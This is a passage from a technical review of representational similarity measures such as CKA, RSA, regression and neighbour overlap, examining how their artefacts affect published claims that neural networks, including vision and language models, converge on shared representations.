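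RSA scores can also be misleadingly low. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), small networks learned to output two features, which ranged from linear functions of the input to harder ones, such as whether a sum is odd. Two networks that both computed the odd-or-even function, on two sets of inputs, had a lower RSA score with each other than either had with a network that computed only linear features. Easy features account for more of a network's variance than hard ones, so they also dominate the distances that RSA compares.

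### Regression and its many settings

Unregularised regression did best in the table of edits because it can rescale and discard units freely. The usual ways to guard against fitting noise are to penalise large weights or compress the features first, but both make the score depend on scale again.

Consider ridge regression with a penalty of 100, the default that Cloos and colleagues used, and 462 inputs, the number in the frontal eye field data. Suppose a unit with a variance of 1 is an exact copy of the target. The penalty shrinks its regression weight to 462/562 of the correct value, and $R^2$ is 0.97. Dividing the unit's activations by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs, but the penalty then shrinks the regression weight to 4.62/104.62 of the correct value, and $R^2$ drops to 0.09.

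*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) shows that scores can be manipulated on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well their activations predict neural recordings. For the IT score, a regression compresses a network's features to 25 combinations, learns to predict 168 recording sites from some of the 3,200 images, and is tested on the rest. Because every step of this calculation is differentiable, the researchers could adjust a network's weights to raise or lower the score while keeping the function it computes the same. One of the networks was the top model on the leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. Changing its IT score left its scores for earlier visual areas (V1, V2 and V4) almost unchanged. Architecture, training objective and data therefore don't fully determine even a cross-validated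 regression score.

A common worry is that networks with more features score higher because the regression has more to choose from, but the direct evidence for this is mixed. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) compared Brain-Score results with the number of features in each model's best layer, after reducing all layers to 1,000 principal components. Having more than 1,000 features was modestly correlated with higher scores for V4 (0.46), but not significantly for IT. Yamins and Nayebi add that the number of features wouldn't explain why early network layers match early visual areas and later layers match later ones, and that untrained networks often predict neural responses well above chance, though usually worse than trained ones. Regression scores, like CKA scores, therefore need to be compared with those of an untrained network.

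High predictivity also does not show which features produced it. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on the same IT recordings to find which visual features drive the predictions. They concluded that prediction accuracy is not a good measure of how well a network and IT align.

A simulation in *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) shows the same problem in comparisons between brain areas. It varied how similarly two artificial areas responded to the stimulus properties that a model captured, and how much they responded to properties the model missed. Regression and RSA scores stayed flat across these changes.

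### The price of sensitivity

An RBF kernel can make CKA much more responsive to small components. In the layer with one component of variance 30 and ten of variance 1, replacing the ten with independent noise gives a linear CKA of 0.99, assuming normally distributed activations and unlimited inputs. Under the same conditions, RBF CKA is 0.96 with a bandwidth equal to the median distance between inputs, 0.82 at half the median, and 0.18 at 0.2 times the median, where it responds more strongly than Procrustes does. The score therefore depends on the bandwidth, which the researcher chooses. Davari and colleagues also showed with their edited networks that an optimiser can push RBF CKA to chosen values.

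As with the components deleted from BERT, a measure's stronger reaction is useful only if the small components hold information. If they are random leftovers of a training run, 0.75 or 0.18 is a false alarm. No score based only on the arrangement of points can distinguish the two cases.

Scores that are more sensitive to small components are also more easily inflated when there are few inputs. Chance correlations between unrelated units are small, and CKA squares them before adding them up, while Bures similarity doesn't. Two unrelated layers of 100 independent units, measured on 1,000 inputs, have a CKA of about 0.09 and a Bures similarity of roughly 0.25.

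Kornblith and colleagues objected that measures ignoring all invertible linear maps have the opposite problem. Regression without a penalty, for example, can't detect that a feature accounts for most of the variance in one network but is barely present in another.

### Scores tied to usable information

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) try to make this choice explicit by defining a family of predictors that can use the representation, such as all linear maps or only rotations. The usable information in a representation about a target is how much the best predictor in that family can reduce prediction error by using the representation.

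This leads to two kinds of score. For representational similarity, the best predictor in the family reconstructs each layer from the other, and the score is the lower $R^2$. For functional similarity, a small connecting layer, or stitcher, feeds one network's activations into the rest of the other network. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the original's, again using the lower of the two directions. Both directions matter because one layer may contain everything in another and more, as when an ignored noise unit gave an $R^2$ of 1.00 one way and 0.50 the other.

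Enlarging the family of predictors can provably never lower the representational score. Two layers can therefore look different when only rotations are allowed but the same when any linear map is allowed. In tests on 58 image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers, larger families scored at least as high as smaller ones for every pair.

More flexible measures can make it harder to tell models apart. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated judgements about triplets of items from each candidate model, then tested whether a flexible fitting procedure could identify which model had produced them. Even with millions of triplets, the procedure identified the correct model less than 80% of the time, because the extra flexibility let wrong models fit almost as well as the right one.

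Across pairs of layers in fully connected networks, Almudévar and Ortega also found that their score for rotation plus a common scale was closely related to CKA ($R^2$ of 0.94) and RSA (0.91). They interpret CKA and RSA as practical proxies for usable information. This interpretation holds for layers like those they tested, but not for the edited examples. Their rotation-and-scale score equals the square of Bures similarity, so it is 0.56 when noise replaces the ten small components, while CKA is 0.99. For the two networks that share a single high-variance unit, it is 0.01 and CKA is 0.93.

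Another proof shows that exact representational similarity, meaning that each layer reconstructs the other without any loss, guarantees functional similarity. A score of 0.99 does not guarantee it, because the missing 1% of the variance may be the part that a task needs. In the experiments, the proportion of pairs with high functional similarity did approach 100% as the representational score approached 1, but these were ordinary trained networks, and nobody was trying to make the two measures disagree. The stitching score avoids this problem for any task that is tested, but it requires training a stitcher for each comparison, and its value depends partly on how well that training goes. The experiments covered only image classifiers, always compared networks of the same general type, and did not include transformers.

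### Agreement among several scores

Reporting several scores helps when the measures ignore different things. A high CKA with a low Procrustes score suggests that one direction dominates both layers. A low CKA with an $R^2$ of 1 in both directions points to rescaling. An $R^2$ of 1 in only one direction suggests that one network contains the other plus something extra.

Disagreement between measures can be hard to interpret without such a pattern. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks with three architectures and three activation functions on two monkey tasks and compared them with the neural recordings. The measures disagreed about which networks most resembled the brain and whether the networks did better than two simple baselines. One baseline compared different neurons from the same recording, and the other kept only the activity common to all conditions. Their software package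 includes about 100 measures, with at least 12 versions of CKA, so a researcher who reports only the most favourable results can find support for many conclusions. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures match up different mechanisms in networks and brains, and that nothing determines which of those mechanisms matter for recognising objects.

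Agreement is no safeguard when the measures share a blind spot. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave half of them an additional loss that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Compared with the ordinary networks, the specialised ones scored as follows, averaged over 20 random seeds:

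| Score | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of how the units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. The measure in the last row represents each unit by its responses to the stimuli and compares the shapes of the resulting clouds of units. It is bound to differ, because the extra loss directly changes those shapes. Better evidence that the networks differ is that the specialised ones used more class-specific pathways and got 28.2% of heavily blurred digits right, against 31.8% for the ordinary ones. That gap is small, and both did badly.

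The first three scores ignore rotations, so they were not designed to detect how a population divides its work among units. Reporting all three amounts to making the same measurement in three similar ways. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity changes over time, has the same weakness. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) claims that only its method links similar representations to similar behaviour in recurrent networks. But when Bertram and colleagues sampled neurons from mouse recordings, either spread across the whole population or clustered in a few groups, the measure stayed near its maximum for both samples, as RSA and CKA did. A nearest-neighbour classifier was the exception, since its accuracy on one set of recordings from mouse visual cortex could fall from 0.80 with the spread-out sample to 0.20 with the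 clustered one.

Yamins and Nayebi expect these disagreements to matter less for hard tasks. They theorize that minimal networks that match on a loose measure for such tasks will also match on a strict one. The evidence from recurrent networks and digit classifiers doesn't contradict them, because those tasks are easy.

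## What the failures mean for published claims that networks converge

The best-known claims that networks converge are about large image classifiers and language models, whose tasks are much harder than recognising digits. Nobody optimised these networks to match one another. The theorems and the manipulated networks show that similarity scores can mislead, but that alone doesn't refute any published claim. A particular score is in doubt only if the same failure plausibly occurs in the networks it compares.

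### From possible to common

When Davari and colleagues trained a network towards a chosen CKA map, gradient descent searched the network's weights for values that produced the chosen scores. Ordinary training includes no such search. Two networks trained separately can still score high while sharing little, but something common to both has to push the score up:

| What could raise the score | Why separately trained networks might have it in common | Does it grow with model size? |
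|---|---|---|
| Few inputs compared with units | Any two wide layers are affected | Yes, if the participation ratio grows |
| Reporting the best of many layer pairs | Deep networks offer more pairs to choose from | Yes |
| A shared outlier | The same inputs or tokens stand out in both | Sometimes |
| One dominant component | Both networks respond most to the same obvious difference between inputs | Unknown |
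| Structure already present in the inputs | Both networks process the same inputs | Not necessarily, since untrained networks inherit it too |

The last column matters because many claims of convergence rest on scores that rise as models get larger or more capable. Inflating every score by the same amount can't produce that rise.

A low score is weak evidence that two networks function differently. The rescaled layer in an earlier example had a CKA of 0.20 with the original, although the outputs were identical. A low CKA does show that the networks arrange inputs differently along their highest-variance directions. Davari and colleagues believe that ordinary training can produce such differences, and they consider the dominant images in large classifiers a natural example of subset translation.

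### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues made the narrowest claim, that linear CKA can match the layers of separately trained networks. The causes in the table don't explain CKA's 99.3% success rate well, because the test compares scores with one another. Raising every score equally wouldn't change which one was highest, and an outlier or component that dominated every layer would make the layers harder to tell apart.

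Correct matching shows that layers at the same depth arrange the images similarly, but not how much of that similarity comes from training. Wide untrained layers at the same depth should also have nearly identical tables, so CKA might match the layers of random networks too.

The claim also doesn't hold for all networks. In the large ResNets that Nguyen and colleagues studied, layers inside a block of high CKA differed greatly between training runs, so matching them across runs may be much less reliable.

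### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare four vision transformers with two ResNets, and found that the two kinds of image classifier organise their layers differently. Within each transformer, representations were highly similar from the lowest layers to the highest, while the lower and higher layers of each ResNet were much less alike. A large group of lower ResNet layers resembled a smaller group of the transformers' lowest layers.

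A dominant component could produce the uniform pattern in the transformers. Suppose an early block adds one component with a variance of 30 to the residual stream, and it stays there. Later blocks then replace 100 other components, each with a variance of 1, with completely different ones. The CKA between the early and late layers is

$$\frac{30^2}{30^2+100}=0.9$$

even though 77% of the variance has changed. Recomputing the map without the largest component would show whether this happens in practice. The same test made the blocks in large ResNets almost disappear, but nobody appears to have published it for the transformers in the 2021 comparison.

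Some evidence suggests the uniformity isn't only an artefact. When Davari and colleagues forced all the layers of a small vision transformer to be dissimilar, its accuracy fell by 3.5 points, so the network may depend on some of what its layers share. The resemblance between the lower layers of the two kinds of network is harder to interpret, because early layers can have high similarity scores before training. Judging it would require a comparison with untrained versions of the same networks.

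### Robust networks

Jones, Springer and colleagues claimed in 2022 that image classifiers are much more alike when they are robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. Training on attacked images makes a network more robust. In their view, robust networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture or starting weights, so studying one would be enough to understand the others. Much of the evidence came from linear CKA on ImageNet photographs.

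The CKA scores behind this claim may reflect one large component that all robust networks share. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* by adding three other measures: Procrustes analysis, the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks, and a measure of topology, such as how the points join into clusters. They compared activations at the last layer before the output, in networks trained at up to five levels of robustness.

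On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures, so the trend there is probably not specific to CKA. The trend did not hold on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class version of ImageNet, where only the overlap between nearest neighbours correlated significantly with robustness.

Klabunde and colleagues also checked whether the networks relied on the same features. They changed a photograph of one class until a network represented it almost exactly as it represented a target photograph of another class. The altered image gained the features that this network relied on, without others that merely accompany them. For a target photograph of a fish, robust networks added fins and the fish's texture but not the dark background. When another network processed these images, the more robust the two networks were, the more similar their representations were, on all three datasets.

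The networks' predictions on ordinary photographs moved in the opposite direction, with two networks choosing the same label less often as robustness increased. For the most robust ImageNet networks, Klabunde and colleagues separated the images on which two networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. CKA, Procrustes analysis and the topological measure all gave higher similarity for the images on which they disagreed. Neighbour overlap was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

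The higher scores could partly reflect the number of images, because uncorrected CKA and Procrustes scores are inflated more for the smaller group. Even if the two groups scored the same, the scores would not show where the networks disagree.

The disagreement seems to come mainly from the output layer. Klabunde and colleagues replaced each network's output layer with a new linear classifier and trained only that. The new classifiers were less accurate, which usually lowers agreement, but they agreed with one another more often than the original networks had. So similar representations seem to make similar predictions possible but do not guarantee them. The 2022 finding holds up for representations on ImageNet, but the broader idea that one robust network can represent all the others does not.

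### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The broadest claim comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

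Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For each image, the researchers found the ten other images that the vision model placed nearest to it, then did the same for its caption in the language model. The neighbour overlap is the fraction of the ten neighbours that were the same in both models, averaged over all the images. It was higher for language models that were better at predicting text, whereas CKA had shown only a weak trend.

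Neighbour overlap avoids several of CKA's problems. It ignores the size of distances, so one input with enormous activations can't determine the score. Its average for unrelated models in this test is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the number of units. But later studies have often used CKA to measure the same kind of convergence, and model size can distort their results much more.

### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

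*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models are unrelated. Larger models have more units, which inflates CKA when there are few inputs. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows.

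Across the 204 pairs of models tested, the ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. At those ratios, two sets of independent Gaussian noise would have a CKA between about 0.16 and 0.89. Real layers' scores are less inflated because their variance lies in fewer directions, but the effect is still large enough to be a serious problem for any claim about trends.

Their solution, permutation calibration, compares the reported score with scores for shuffled data. With 200 shuffles, the procedure is:

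1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with one layer from each model, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random caption, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model. Recompute all the scores and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the previous step until there are 200 shuffled results.
4. Sort the real result together with the 200 shuffled ones. The 191st smallest of these 201 numbers is the threshold $\tau$.
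5. Convert the real result $s$ into the calibrated score $\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$.

If the two models were unrelated, the real result would be equally likely to have any rank among the 201 results, so it would exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. A perfect score is still 1.

The shuffle has to be the same for all layers because neighbouring layers are usually similar. Separate shuffles would make the layers' chance scores vary independently, and the highest of them would then be too high a threshold.

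Suppose a pair of small models has a raw CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, and a pair of large models has a raw CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.077, so the larger models score higher before calibration and lower after it.

### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on the same number of Wikipedia pairs with three families of language models and five of vision models. They measured how strongly each score followed the language models' capability ranking. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes analysis, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Comparing video models with language models gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA had no trend with size, while neighbour overlap rose for the two largest video models.

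The Aristotelian representation hypothesis holds that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs. It is weaker than the Platonic representation hypothesis, since two models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours.

They also concluded that the models do not agree on the distances between neighbours, because CKA with a narrow RBF kernel showed no alignment after calibration. This is weak evidence because a narrow kernel can also give shuffled data a score near 1, so the calibrated score could be zero even if the distances partly agreed.

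Shuffling can't remove every artefact either, because it corrects only for the part of a score that remains when the inputs are mismatched. If the same input is an extreme outlier in both models, it dominates CKA when the inputs are correctly matched. In most shuffles the two outliers are no longer paired, and the score drops to about 0.001. The calibrated score would then be nearly 1 even if the models agreed on nothing else.

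### Whether calibration removed a real trend

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) challenges the conclusion about global convergence. For a single pair of layers, shuffled data have an average CKA of $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}/(n-1)$, as explained earlier. The threshold for a whole pair of models should therefore be close to the largest of these averages over all layer pairs, which comes from the layers with the highest participation ratios, but the highest real score may come from different layers.

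The large pair of models discussed earlier had a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.35. If the 0.40 came from two layers that score only 0.05 on shuffled data, and the 0.35 came from two other layers, calibrating the first two against their own shuffled scores would give about 0.37 instead of 0.077. The lower number is still the right one for deciding whether *any* layers match better than chance, but it is a poor measure of how similar the models are because it depends on layers that didn't produce the raw score.

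Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. For each family, they computed the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models, before and after calibrating the highest score:

| Family | Smallest and largest model (billions of parameters) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 and 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 and 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 and 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
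| Pythia | 0.07 and 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the largest shuffled average. After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When layers were fixed in advance, at mid depth or at the end of the network, the trend had the same sign with and without calibration in every family. Calibration changed the trends of neighbour overlap and debiased CKA by at most 0.06, as expected, because their chance levels are the same for every pair of layers.

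Shi and colleagues recorded in advance their prediction that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score would preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but this method also reversed it, to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for any of their trends to be statistically significant. Still, the results show that losing the CKA trend after calibration doesn't establish a lack of global convergence, although the raw trend wasn't good evidence for it either.

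Preprocessing can also reverse a trend. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before comparing models. With capping, the BLOOMZ trends at mid depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the average shuffled score. When Shi and colleagues only scaled each activation vector to length 1, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Capping changes only extreme values, so outliers probably caused the reversal. It occurred in one model family at one depth, but it means that even the trend in neighbour overlap can depend on how researchers treat outliers.

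### How fine the shared structure is

In a set of only 1,024 images, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a neighbour overlap of 0.135 between a vision model and a language model on the original test set. The overlap fell to 0.008 when both models' neighbours came from a pool of 15 million images and captions.

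Two models could reach an overlap of 0.135 by agreeing only on about 14 broad categories. Suppose they sort 1,024 items into the same groups of 75 but order the items within each group at random. Each model then picks an item's ten nearest neighbours from the same 74 candidates, so the expected overlap is 10/74, or 0.135.

This model is too simple. It predicts an overlap of only 0.014 for the single nearest neighbour, but Koepke and colleagues measured 0.058, so the real models share some finer structure. To produce an overlap of 0.008 on 15 million items, the simple model would need groups of about 1,250 items, or about 12,000 groups. That is much finer than 14 categories but far from agreement on individual images.

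Chance can't explain the result either, because ten random neighbours out of 15 million would give an overlap of less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues accept that the overlap is far above chance, but they argue that full convergence would require agreement at every level of detail. They found that vision and language models agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same modality do, but differ in how they organise items within a category. Better language models and more detailed captions didn't close the gap. In newer language models, alignment with vision models stopped rising as capability increased.

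Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the choice of ten neighbours. In a larger collection, ten neighbours cover a much smaller region, so the score measures agreement on finer distinctions. In their own test, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384, but it stayed almost constant when the number of neighbours grew in proportion. For language models that differed only in their random seed, the overlap hardly changed even with a fixed number of neighbours.

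This explanation is consistent with the conclusion that vision and language models share mainly coarse structure. The results for different seeds support that conclusion, since models that are alike at fine scales keep their overlap as the collection grows.

### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a reply to the Aristotelian view, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that the two measures it compares differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, they added a global measure that, like neighbour overlap, ignores the size of distances.

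The measure compares the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The score is the proportion of links that appear in both trees. After calibration, the score generally rose with model capacity, as neighbour overlap did, so You and colleagues concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

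Shi and colleagues show that this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If it didn't, replacing one of the input's links with a link to its nearest neighbour would make the tree shorter. In pairs of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. In nearly all pairs, the trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grew with model size.

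You and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on distances. They gave each shared link a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models, each relative to that model's typical large distance, and $\tau$ here sets how closely they must agree. As they made the requirement stricter, the trend with model capacity flattened for both kinds of link.

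Smaller values of $\tau$ make the test much stricter. If two lengths differ by 1%, the weight is 0.99 for $\tau=1$, 0.37 for $\tau=0.01$ and almost zero for $\tau=0.0001$. Separately trained networks would almost never pass the strictest test, even if their distances were very similar. The result shows that models don't converge on nearly exact distances, but their distances may still have much in common.

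Two models could in principle agree on every neighbour and still have a low CKA, if one model's distances were a stretched version of the other's that kept their order. Shi and colleagues looked for such a relationship in real vision and language models. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about another 0.1% of the mismatch between the models' squared distances, so this kind of stretching doesn't explain the mismatch.

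### What would make networks converge

The Platonic hypothesis predicts more convergence as models and datasets grow. Shi and colleagues found a simple case in which more data doesn't help. They trained linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs and then reconstruct them, and counted two runs as matching if their CKA was at least 0.99. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs matched at any training set size, and none of 500 pairs matched in a calculation with unlimited data. With weight decay, the runs matched reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

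This agrees with Braun and colleagues' result that small-norm solutions have a single similarity table and others don't. The experiments on nonlinear networks were less clear, and several contradicted the predictions from the linear case. Most large models use some form of weight decay, so this isn't a counterexample to the Platonic hypothesis. But it suggests that any convergence could come from the training method rather than from the data describing one reality.

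*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to the same step. It argues that even if the scores are sound, convergence of representations doesn't justify the view that they depict a single underlying reality. It recommends examining how models use their representations in tasks.

### The choice of inputs

Each of these studies uses a chosen set of inputs, and no calibration corrects for that choice. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured the effect of the choice on speech models, where they could check the scores against a known answer. A vowel's sound depends mainly on two resonances of the vocal tract, which phoneticians can measure from a recording. These measurements place each vowel category in a plane, so the distances between vowels are known without using any model.

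Khaous and Wisniewski averaged each model's activations over all the recordings of a vowel and used RSA to compare the distances between vowels in the model with the measured distances. They tested 27 representations on fifteen languages. The median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple spectral features that involve no learning, and 0.50 for untrained networks. The gap of interest, between the trained models and the spectral features, was 0.0545 in the test of vowel choice.

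Khaous and Wisniewski's data has 28 vowel categories for English. They drew 500 random subsets of each of six sizes and recomputed the gap for each subset. Two researchers who each picked five categories at random would get gaps that differ by an average of 0.146, which is about 2.7 times the 0.0545 gap itself. When the choice was limited to sets of vowels about as spread out as those of real languages, the difference was still about twice that gap. The number of categories had almost no influence on the average gap.

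Whether the models kept their order depended on how many vowels were in the comparison. The table gives the average rank correlation between the orderings from two random subsets:

| Number of vowel categories | All 27 representations | The 16 trained models and spectral features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The rankings of the models were fairly stable with 14 or more categories but not with five, where the shift of 0.146 occurred. Some languages in the study, including Spanish and Polish, have about five vowels.

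Grouping the inputs more coarsely also favoured weak models. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. A strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224.

In many comparisons of neural networks, each row of the activation matrix is a single image or sentence, so there are no categories to merge. Researchers still choose which inputs to include. In the speech study, they had to set a minimum vowel duration. Raising it from 0 to 100 milliseconds changed the gap for Polish from −0.047 to −0.002, nearly eliminating the spectral features' lead. It also changed the order of the languages, and the rank correlation between their gaps before and after was only 0.51. A claim that a speech model represents one language better than another could therefore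 depend on a cutoff that, according to Khaous and Wisniewski, papers never report.
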